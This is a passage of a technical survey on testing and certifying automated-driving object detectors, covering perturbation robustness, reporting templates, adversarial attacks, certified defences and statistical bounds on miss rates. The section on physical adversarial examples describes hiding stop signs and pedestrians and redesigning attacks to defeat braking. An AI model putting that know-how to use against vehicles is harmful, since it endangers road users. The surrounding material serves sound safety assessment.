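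On 100 images of race tracks, the mean first failure over all seven conditions rose from 0.839 for the baseline to 0.896 for the second version. The third and fourth versions were slightly worse than the second but still better than the baseline. Most of the gain came from a few conditions. The mean rose from 0.65 to 0.925 for sun flare and from 0.867 to the maximum for brightening, while rain and darkening improved by only two to five percentage points. In snow, every retrained version did worse than the baseline, which scored 0.724 compared with 0.697 for the best of them.

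Pettersen and Zhu suggest that further training brings diminishing returns and may make a detector forget what it learned. But the second version differs from the baseline in two ways, so its gain may come partly from the extra cone images. The developers also trained on the same seven kinds of synthetic effect that the test used, so the result is weak evidence of how a detector would perform in weather that looks different.

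Michaelis and colleagues try to prevent this by forbidding developers to train on any of the 15 perturbations in the benchmark. They provide four others for checks during development. Their own method, adding repainted images to the normal training data, follows the rule because repainting is not one of the 15. It raised the score on perturbed images from 18.2 to 20.4 on COCO and from 12.2 to 17.2 on Cityscapes. It lowered the score on clean images by 1.7 points on COCO and 0.1 on Cityscapes.

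*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) also reports significantly better performance in unseen environments after training on perturbed images. But Mohamed and Huang's fog-trained detectors had no advantage in real fog. A manufacturer therefore needs to test a retrained detector on real images and on perturbations that were absent from training. It also needs to repeat the clean-image test in case retraining has made ordinary performance worse.

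### An industrial case

Most of these studies use public detectors and datasets. In *Robustness Testing of a Machine Learning-based Road Object Detection System* (2022), Wozniak, Segura Rueda and colleagues tested an industrial detector on altered images and compared it with reference models. They found that both the detector and the measures used to evaluate it could be improved. A follow-up with further co-authors, *Robustness Testing of an Industrial Road Object Detection System* (2023), looked at changes in hardware and software and at retraining with altered images.

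The detector comes from the French company Lacroix and finds people and five types of vehicle in images from cameras at road junctions. *Robustness Assessment of AI-Based 2D Object Detection Systems* (2024) describes the system in detail. Its developers trained it on 30,000 images taken by day and night in France and Vietnam. They mainly wanted to know whether it still worked with other cameras or image-processing settings, since equipment is likely to differ between the cities that install it. The testers had no access to the model's internals, which protected the company's sensitive information. All 2,645 test images were taken in France by day, so the results provide little evidence of how the detector performs at night, even with the same equipment.

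The 2024 paper argues that the number of misses is among the most important measures for this system and should be as close as possible to zero. It also proposes a rule for how much performance may change:

|performance on original images − performance on altered images| ≤ ε(*d*)

Here *d* is the distance between the original and altered images, and ε(*d*) is the change that testers will accept at that distance. For the road system, *d* is 1 minus the *structural similarity index*, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. A perturbation's own scale can be uneven by this measure. When the testers simulated the colour fringes of a poor lens, a setting of 0.25 gave a distance of 0.223 and the maximum setting of 1 gave 0.303, so the first quarter of the scale produced almost three quarters of the maximum distance.

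The paper works through the full rule for a second system, which detects lesions in medical scans. The rule allows performance to change by 0.01 up to an image distance of 0.25, beyond which an expert judged the images significantly harder to read. The system's recall fell by 0.126 at a distance of 0.154, so it failed. Past 0.25, the allowed change equals the distance, so it jumps from 0.01 to 0.25 at the boundary. Just past that boundary, a pedestrian detector under the same rule could lose 25 percentage points of recall and still pass. Image distance also predicts performance loss only weakly. Michaelis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between structural similarity and the performance a detector retained.

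In a discussion with five engineers from the testing company Kereval, three agreed that setting a threshold for acceptable performance was difficult. Some had avoided the problem in similar projects by gradually degrading the images. This method shows where performance declines, but engineers still need a limit based on the hazard to decide whether the decline is acceptable.

### A template for reporting results

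A test report should start with the detector version, the confidence threshold the vehicle will use and the IoU required for a match. It should then give the miss rate for each condition, severity, distance and class. The following invented example uses a threshold of 0.35 and an IoU of 0.5, and every object appears in both a clear and a foggy version of the same image:

| Visibility in fog | Class | Distance | Objects | Missed in clear image | Missed in fog | Miss rate in fog |
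|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | Adult | 10–30 m | 400 | 4 | 6 | 1.5% |
| 300 m | Adult | 30–50 m | 400 | 20 | 32 | 8% |
| 150 m | Adult | 10–30 m | 400 | 4 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 150 m | Adult | 30–50 m | 400 | 20 | 56 | 14% |
| 150 m | Child | 10–30 m | 60 | 3 | 6 | 10% |
| 150 m | Child | 30–50 m | 60 | 9 | 21 | 35% |

At a visibility of 150 metres, the overall miss rate is about 10%, compared with 35% for children at 30 to 50 metres. The assessor can compare each row with the distance the vehicle needs to stop.

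The clear-image column shows how many people the detector missed without fog, but the two totals do not show whether it missed the same people in both conditions. Suppose that 16 of the 56 adults missed in fog in the fourth row were also missed in the clear images. Fog then caused 40 new misses, and the detector found four people in fog whom it had missed in clear air. A test that only compared the two outputs would count 44 changes, including four improvements, and leave out the 16 people missed both times. All 56 misses matter for safety, and engineers can use the 40 new ones to study the effect of fog.

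The report also needs the number of false detections per image for each condition and severity, at the same threshold. Otherwise a manufacturer could lower the threshold until the miss rates looked acceptable, without revealing the extra false detections that might make the car brake for objects such as litter bins.

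## Searching for and bounding the worst case

The miss rates in a test report are averages over the images that testers produced. Suppose that one in a million of the possible changes to an image, up to a certain strength, makes the detector miss a pedestrian. Testers who try 1,000 random changes have about a 0.1% chance of finding one that does. If the only threat is camera noise, this hardly matters, because the noise will produce such changes just as rarely. But someone who wants to hide a pedestrian or a sign can search for them deliberately.

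Testers can search for a change to the image that makes the detector fail, or they can try to prove that no such change exists. A successful search produces an image that anyone can check, but after a failed search, a better one might still succeed. A proof, usually called a *certificate*, covers every change in a stated set, including those nobody has tried, but nothing outside that set.

### Adversarial tests

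An *adversarial test* is a search for a change to the image that makes the detector fail. In a *white-box* test, the testers have full access to the model, so their software can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust the image in small steps to make the detector miss an object, mislabel it or misplace its box. In a *black-box* test, they lack this access, so they often develop the change on a public detector and then check whether it also works on the detector under test.

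Digital tests alter stored pixel values, which an attacker on the road could do only with access to the camera's data. Physical tests use printed stickers, posters or clothing, which must work from many distances and angles and in changing light. A *hiding attack* makes the detector miss a real object, and an *appearing attack* makes it report one that is not there.

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare, and *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls for standard evaluation protocols. Most papers count the frames in which the detector misses the object, which does not show what the vehicle would do.

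### Whether the vehicle still stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from detectors make a vehicle run the sign. They printed signs with patterns from three published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. In a driving simulator, they randomly deleted the sign from the detector's output to match the measured rates, while the tracker, planner and controller ran as usual.

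The tests covered five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of frames, but they caused no violations. They worked best at long range. Between 15 and 20 metres, for example, YOLOv3 still detected one altered sign in 90% of frames. At 30 mph the car needed only about 15 metres to brake, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

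The frame counts also need to be compared with counts for an unaltered sign. The attack on YOLOv2 had the highest success rate, an average of 71% over the nine distance ranges. But YOLOv2 could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same calculation gives the unaltered sign a "success rate" of about 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

Whether an attack caused violations depended on the vehicle's settings. With tracker settings from two real driving programs, one of the original attacks on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% and 50% of runs at 35 mph when the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, but none when it braked at 6. With the gentler braking, the car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack works well.

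Results were worse for pedestrians than for stop signs. When the pedestrian wore a patterned T-shirt from a published attack, collisions occurred in 47% of simulated runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. No runs used an ordinary shirt for comparison, so some of these collisions may involve pedestrians the detectors would have missed anyway.

The team then redesigned the stop-sign attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking, and the violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. A manufacturer that had tested only the original attacks would have concluded too early that its vehicle was safe from this kind of attack.

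The simulation may also understate the danger because it deleted detections independently in each frame. Real misses tend to last several frames in a row, which makes them harder for a tracker to fill in.

### Tests on cars already on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, tested four recent commercial car models that show recognised signs on a display. They reproduced three hiding attacks and developed each on two public detectors, which gave six altered versions of each sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both. This made five pairs of car and sign type, and 30 combinations with the six versions. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather.

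Two of the 30 combinations hid the sign. Both worked in all three runs, and both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to other detectors. Three runs are few, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight.

The team suggests that memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had remembered the sign. To beat such a memory, a hiding attack must work during the whole approach, whereas an appearing attack needs to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and *fᵢ* is the attack's success rate in stretch *i*. The chances of success over the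 whole approach are then:

hiding = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₘ*

appearing = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *fₘ*)

If the success rate is 50% in each of five stretches, a hiding attack succeeds overall 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. The average over frames would be 50% for both. For one published hiding attack, the measured average was 56.8%, but the formula gives an overall success rate of only 6.6%.

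The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which may be wrong. For example, if the light makes a sticker work for the whole approach on half of all days and not at all on the other half, both kinds of attack succeed 50% of the time.

Memory also does not explain which cars resisted the altered stop signs. The one car without memory recognised all six, while the car that missed two had memory. Differences between the cars' detectors probably matter at least as much as memory.

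A later test supports the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that two commercial systems accepted fake signs in 97% of runs. Both studies measured success by what the car displayed, so neither shows whether a car would have braked or failed to brake.

### Median smoothing

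However many attacks a detector withstands, someone may invent a better one. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, presented what they believe was the first certified defence for object detectors. Their method, *median smoothing*, works with any detector and requires no retraining:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Remove most of the noise with a denoising program and run the detector on every copy.
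3. Group and sort the boxes by position and class, so that boxes for the same object line up across the copies.
4. For each edge of a box, sort the 2,000 values and use the median as the final position.
5. Take one value from each side of the median as the lower and upper bounds for that edge.

The guarantee covers every change to the image smaller than a limit ε. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A small change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, but the new cloud still largely overlaps with the old one. This limits how far the median can move. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, the median stays between these two percentiles of the original results:

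lower percentile = Φ(−ε ÷ σ)

upper percentile = Φ(ε ÷ σ)

Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. In a sorted list of 2,000 values, these are about the 150th and the 1,850th. Because the copies are only a sample, the method uses wider bounds, roughly the 100th and the 1,900th values, so that each holds with 99.999% confidence. If these wider bounds for the left edge of a pedestrian's box are 194 and 207 pixels, no change smaller than ε can move the smoothed edge outside that range. The same procedure bounds the class label.

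This certificate is therefore statistical. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of certificates, likewise describes smoothing for classifiers as a sampled estimate with confidence bounds.

Smoothing lowers accuracy and requires much more computation. On 5,000 COCO images, YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.7% without smoothing and 31.9% with it, before any attack. The certified average precision, the level below which no change within the limit can push the smoothed detector, was 4.2%. Smoothing also takes 2,000 detector runs per image, or 60,000 a second at 30 frames a second. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, so a vehicle that relies on it has to run that detector instead of the original.

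When Chiang and colleagues attacked the smoothed detector, its recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the certified bound is probably very loose. The true worst case lies between the damage from their attack and the damage the certificate allows, and a stronger attack might narrow that gap by doing more damage.

### From a range of pixels to a range of boxes

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) calculates bounds without sampling. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, studied a small detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft and returns a single box.

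The simplest version of the calculation is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit. Suppose two pixels have values of 100 and 60, and each may change by up to 2 levels. A unit computes half the first value minus a quarter of the second, so its normal output is 50 − 15 = 35. Over the allowed range, its lowest output is 49 − 15.5 = 33.5 and its highest is 51 − 14.5 = 36.5. If the left edge of the box is twice this output plus 30, its normal position is 100 pixels and it can range from 97 to 103.

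For a real network, the software repeats this through every layer until each of the four edges has a range. It then finds the lowest IoU that any box within these ranges could have with the true box. Cohen and colleagues show that the lowest IoU always occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, so the software needs to check only 2⁴ = 16 boxes. Chiang and colleagues use the same check for their smoothed boxes.

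For example, a detector might exactly match a true box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall in the original image. If each edge can move by up to 3 pixels, the worst case is a box that shrinks on all sides to 34 × 94 pixels. Its IoU is 3,196 ÷ 4,000, or about 0.80, so the box is certified at a required IoU of 0.5. If each edge can move by up to 10 pixels, the worst box measures 20 × 80 pixels, its IoU is 0.40 and certification fails.

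The network may never produce that smaller box, because the pixel values that push the left edge inwards may push the right edge outwards. Interval arithmetic ignores such connections. If a later layer subtracted the value of the unit in the example from itself, the result would always be 0, but interval arithmetic would give a range from −3 to 3. These errors add up over many layers. In the experiments, plain interval arithmetic through the network certified no boxes, so the team also used a method called CROWN, which accounts for some of the connections.

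The table gives the best results on the runway images at a required IoU of 0.5. The conversion to brightness levels assumes that pixel values in the experiment ran from 0 to 1:

| Allowed change | Setting | Brightness levels out of 255 | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel value moves separately | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 97.2% |
| Every pixel value moves separately | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 75.0% |
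| Every pixel value moves separately | 0.0008 | 0.2 | 27.8% |
| All pixel values move together | 0.004 | 1 | 94.4% |
| All pixel values move together | 0.008 | 2 | 66.7% |

The team selected 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather, though the percentages in the table match counts out of 36.

An image can lack a certificate even if the detector cannot fail on it. With the same network and images, a cruder calculation of the worst IoU reduced the share certified at 0.0004 from 97.2% to 25%.

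A certificate for the detector also does not cover the software that uses its boxes. Cohen and colleagues combined their results with published results for a network that locates parts of the runway within the detected box. The detector alone was fully certified up to a noise setting of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the two stages together were fully certified only up to 10⁻⁸.

### The size of networks that can be verified

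The runway detector takes 256 × 256 pixel images. Three convolutional layers detect local patterns, and three further layers turn these patterns into a box. Computing the bounds for the network took most of the computing time, and the IoU step added almost none. Cohen and colleagues did not cover common detectors such as YOLO or the removal of duplicate boxes, which they left to future work.

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a simplified YOLOv2 whose main part is a much smaller network. It takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and returns 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. The adult in the earlier camera example, 35 pixels tall at 50 metres, would fill two thirds of the image's height.

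To pass, the network must still detect the original object with sufficient confidence in at least one box. It could pass while also reporting several objects that are not there, so the test covers misses but not false detections. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) keeps the same benchmark. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors harder to attack, describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

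### How certified changes compare with fog

Research on image classifiers often uses a set in which every pixel value may move by up to 8 of 255 levels. This is about 80 times the change at which 97.2% of the runway images were certified, but it is still tiny compared with the effect of weather. Fog that lets through 20% of an object's light, with an airlight of 200, changes a pixel value of 50 to:

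0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 200 = 170

The pixel moves by 120 levels, 15 times the limit. To stay within 8 levels, the fog would have to let through almost 95% of the light. For an object 80 metres away, that means a visibility of about 4.4 km, which is haze at most. A sticker falls outside the set for a different reason, since it changes relatively few pixels but may change them by 100 levels or more.

Raising the limit to 120 levels would not solve the problem, because any image with pixel values between 10 and 240 could then become a uniform grey, in which no detector can find a pedestrian. A useful set would have to use the fog equation to calculate every pixel from a density that varies between two limits. The runway results suggest this could help, because the team certified changes about ten times larger when all pixels changed together. But such a certificate would depend on every simplification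 in the fog model, including its even density and constant airlight.

### What each result establishes

A successful attack shows that the detector can fail under one particular change. Engineers can reproduce the failure, look for its cause and use it to test the next version. To learn whether the failure is a hazard, they have to repeat the attack with the tracker, planner and brakes connected, at several speeds, using an unaltered object as a control.

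When a search finds no detector failures, the result applies only to that search. An assessor should ask which attacks the testers tried, how much access they had to the model, and whether they adapted the attacks to this detector and vehicle. Otherwise a manufacturer could report no failures by choosing weak or outdated attacks.

A certificate rules out every failure within its set of perturbed images, but only around the images checked. If the limit is a tenth of a brightness level and the camera stores only whole levels, the set around an image before resizing contains no other image the camera could produce. Even with a limit of a few levels, sensor noise may put the next frame from a parked car outside the set, and an image of a different pedestrian will fall outside it. For images the vehicle has yet to record, the share certified is only an estimate, which in the runway study came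 from a few dozen images of one airport.

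## How many tests support a claimed miss rate

A miss rate is measured on a limited number of images, so the true rate may be higher. To judge how much higher, testers should count *encounters*. An encounter is one meeting of the vehicle with one object and usually spans many frames.

### A test without misses

Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in a share *p* of all encounters, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of *n* encounters without a miss is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on the miss rate, testers look for the *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

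(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. If a detector has no misses in 3,000 encounters, the test supports an upper bound on the miss rate of 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1% or more would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss at most 5% of the time. This does not mean a passing detector has a 95% probability of having a miss rate below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew about the detector before the test.

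Good detectors often fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of finishing with no misses, and even at 0.01% the chance is 74%. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore calculates, in its sample-size example, how likely a test is to establish the required bound for a system with a given true failure rate. A manufacturer can improve its chances with a larger test that allows some misses.

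### When some misses occur

With *k* misses in *n* encounters, the bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer misses would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* encounters out of *n*. The equation gives these exact bounds:

| Misses | Bound after 3,000 encounters | Encounters needed for a bound of 0.1% |
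|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 0.56% | 17,000 |

In the hypothetical fog report two sections back, the detector missed 6 of 60 children at 10 to 30 metres. The measured miss rate is 10%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 19%.

The normal approximation, a common shortcut, is inaccurate when there are few misses. It replaces *k* misses by *k* + 1.645 × √*k*, which gives 2.6 for one miss instead of the exact 4.7, and zero for no misses. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on the normal distribution. The criticism is less fair to RAND's report, *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock use the approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures.

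Testers must also fix the allowed number of misses in advance. Suppose they plan to accept a detector if it has no misses in 3,000 encounters, but after seeing one miss they extend the test to 4,700 and accept the detector if it has no more. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% then passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### Frames and altered copies

Successive frames in an encounter look alike, as in the earlier stop-sign example, so they are not independent. The rule of three requires independent trials, so a test of 1,000 encounters with 30 frames each does not support a bound of 0.01% per frame, even if the detector misses nothing in all 30,000 frames.

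The *design effect* measures how much information this similarity costs. For *m* frames per encounter with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, it is:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 30 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1. The 30,000 frames therefore carry about as much information as 1,100 independent frames (30,000 ÷ 27.1). The bound on the miss rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.27%, close to the 0.3% that follows from counting 1,000 encounters. Counting encounters is also safer, because nobody can estimate the correlation between misses from a test with no misses.

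*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, assumes that faulty frames occur independently. If 10% of frames are faulty, its formula puts the chance of at least 14 faulty frames out of 55 at about 0.08%. But if the detector misses one object in ten in all 55 frames and never misses the other nine, the chance is 10%, more than 100 times as high.

Encounters can be correlated too. The 1,604 fog frames in S2R-Bench probably come from only about 24 stretches of road. If each stretch has its own kind of fog, and the detector either works in that fog or doesn't, a test with no misses on these frames supports an upper bound of about 12% on the miss rate, not the 0.2% that 1,604 independent frames would support.

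Perturbed copies of a photograph raise the same problem. Applying 15 perturbations at five levels to 100 photographs produces 7,500 images. If the correlation between versions of the same photograph is 0.5, the design effect is 38, so the images provide about as much evidence as 197 independent ones. More copies would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed the number of photographs divided by the correlation, which is 200 here. The copies show how each perturbation affects these 100 scenes, but testers need more photographs to get evidence about other scenes.

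### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Test sets usually contain far more fog than the road does, so a plain average over the test images is not the miss rate in traffic. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog, where the detector misses 20% of pedestrians, and its miss rate in all other conditions is 0.1%. The overall rate is:

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.2% + 0.099% ≈ 0.3%

Fog accounts for two thirds of the misses but only one encounter in a hundred. An equal-weight average of the two conditions gives a miss rate of about 10%, more than 30 times the true rate. If the manufacturer excludes fog from the operational design domain (ODD) and the vehicle reliably stays out of it, the miss rate falls to 0.1%.

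The result is valid only for places with that much fog. In a city where 5% of encounters are foggy, the same detector would miss about 1.1% of pedestrians. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say of software in general that test cases have to be statistically representative of operational use, and that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another.

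The frequency of each condition is also an estimate and needs its own bound. *The missing link* estimates the share of crowded scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, with a 99% confidence interval. The interval accounts for the limited number of images, but not for differences between KITTI's roads and those where the vehicle will drive. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* combines a bound on perception failures with a bound on the number of obstacles per kilometre. If each bound has 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95% confidence.

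Random sampling is a slow way to learn about rare conditions. Of 3,000 random encounters, about 30 would be in fog, and even if the detector found every pedestrian in them, the upper bound on the miss rate in fog would be 9.5%. To get a bound of 0.1% for a condition, testers need 3,000 encounters in that condition with no misses. Doing this for all 252 situations in the coverage grids of Shahbeigi and colleagues would take 756,000 encounters.

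### Labels, repeated tests and retraining

All these bounds assume that the labels are correct. Suppose annotators overlook 1% of pedestrians, mostly faint figures, and the detector misses half of those. The scoring software does not count these misses, although they amount to 0.5% of all pedestrians, five times a claimed miss rate of 0.1%. Annotators may also label a poster as a pedestrian, and the software then counts a false miss if the detector ignores it. Rechecking only the reported misses removes the false ones but does not find the uncounted ones. To find those, testers also need to search a random sample of images again, with a second annotator or lidar. Finding no overlooked pedestrian among 10,000 would support a bound of 0.03% on the share that annotators overlook.

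Reusing one test set also weakens the result. If a developer tries 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one gets through 3,000 encounters without a miss is up to 64%. If the 20 versions are fixed in advance, testers can apply the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% error by 20 and raises the required number of encounters without a miss to about 6,000. This correction does not help if developers use each result to improve the next version, because they may fix misses on the pedestrians in this test set without improving detection of other pedestrians. A final test needs images that the developers have not seen.

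Choosing the confidence threshold on the test data can be equally misleading. Suppose testers divide 3,000 encounters into 100 conditions with 30 each, and in each condition set the threshold just low enough to find all 30 pedestrians. They report no misses in 3,000 encounters, which seems to support a miss rate of 0.1%. But a new pedestrian has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring lower than all 30 tested in the same condition, so the expected miss rate is about 3.2%. If the testers set a single threshold for all 3,000 encounters in the same way, the bound on misses would still hold, because the chance of a lower score would be only 1 in 3,001. It is simpler to choose all thresholds on other images and leave them unchanged during the test.

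After a detector is retrained, the old test count no longer applies. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the new version for a long time without a failure from the fix. The problem is especially hard for detectors because retraining changes the whole network. Engineers may be able to reuse some of the old evidence if they can show that the new version is at least as good as the old one, but Pettersen and Zhu's retrained cone detectors did worse in snow even though they improved overall.

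### Failures too rare to test for

If a manufacturer may accept one missed stop sign in 200, as in the earlier calculation of a pass mark, 600 independent encounters without a miss are enough to support that rate. The number of encounters needed becomes unmanageable when the permitted failure rate is very low, as it is for whole systems on which lives depend.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the average time to the first failure would still be 114 years.

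Predicting reliability from how debugging progresses does not solve the problem. In one program in their paper, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps only with slow systems. A system that receives one input a day could be tested in 1.3 years at a tenth of a second per input, but a detector processes many frames a second.

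Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer with no prior opinion of a program, they calculate the chance that it runs for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure:

chance of no failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To give it the same chance of running for another billion hours, we would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without failure.

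For cars, Kalra and Paddock start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that automated vehicles do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that automated vehicles do no worse than the human injury rate.

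In a mailing-list exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the same distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and such a fleet would drive the shorter distance of 275 million miles in about five months. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a manufacturer can show before it sells the cars. The fleet's software would also change many times in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones quotes, defends the calculation as a check on exaggerated claims, because the required distance is long even on the assumption that neither the car nor the traffic changes.

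A manufacturer might try to avoid the problem by combining two sensors and testing each separately. If a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person in one encounter in a million. With a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors, the rate is:

0.001² + 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000011

That is 11 in a million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that redundancy saves as much testing as independence would only if the correlation between subsystem errors is about as small as the failure rate of a single subsystem. For weakly correlated errors, the paper's best-case figure is 36.9 billion frames. It adds that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature and that developers need tests to demonstrate them.

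### Starting from earlier evidence

A manufacturer already knows something about its detector before the final test. Bayesian methods use this knowledge by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible miss rates based on earlier evidence, and updating it with the test results. But a full distribution contains many details that no evidence supports.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an approach that needs less detail and is now called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence justifies, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.01%". The method then uses the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim among all those that fit this statement.

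Suppose the claim is a miss rate of at most 0.1%. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 0.01%, where a good detector is least likely to have a clean test. It puts the other 10% just above 0.1%, where a bad detector is most likely to have one. After *n* encounters without a miss, the confidence in the claim is at least:

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after about 830 encounters instead of 3,000. The saving depends entirely on the initial confidence:

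| Initial confidence in a miss rate of at most 0.01% | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence in 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 75% | 2,050 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor already has the required confidence, so the test is unnecessary. The earlier evidence therefore needs as much scrutiny as the test, and it must support a stricter limit than the claimed one. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the miss rate is below 0.1%, the claimed limit, then the least favourable detectors on either side of that limit have almost the same miss rate, and no number of encounters without a miss raises the confidence above 90%.

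Under this method, a single miss greatly increases the number of encounters needed. Suppose the assessor is also certain that the miss rate is not below one in a million. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 830 encounters without a miss, but about 7,700 in total with one. The exact bound, which uses no prior, takes 4,700 with one miss. The method needs more because, after a miss, the least favourable assumption is that a good detector has a miss rate of one in a million. Under that assumption, a miss strongly suggests that the detector is bad.

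*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when records do not separate misses from false alarms. Its example is a monitor that either allows or stops a vehicle's planned action. If the monitor has not failed, separating the two makes no difference. After one failure of a known type, confidence in the monitor can drop to zero and never recover, because the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor would almost never fail in that way. An assessor who sees only the total number of failures can regain confidence after a finite number of correct decisions, so they may end up too optimistic. Assuming a minimum rate for each type of failure makes recovery possible, but that assumption needs its own evidence. The paper does not model errors in the labels.

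Correlated tests can also invalidate the Bayesian calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the probability of a failure depends on whether the previous test failed. If a detector with a miss rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of missing again after each miss, it has about a 74% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss, compared with 5% if misses were independent.

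Salako and Zhao modelled an assessor who saw a 5% chance that the tests were positively correlated. As tests without failures accumulated, the assessor's confidence rose, peaked and eventually fell towards zero. Tests that are too easy, or a scoring method that overlooks failures, can become a more likely explanation for a very long run without failures than a reliable system. This is a worst-case result, and an assessor can address it by showing that the test images are hard enough and the labels are correct.

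### Testing more where failures are likely

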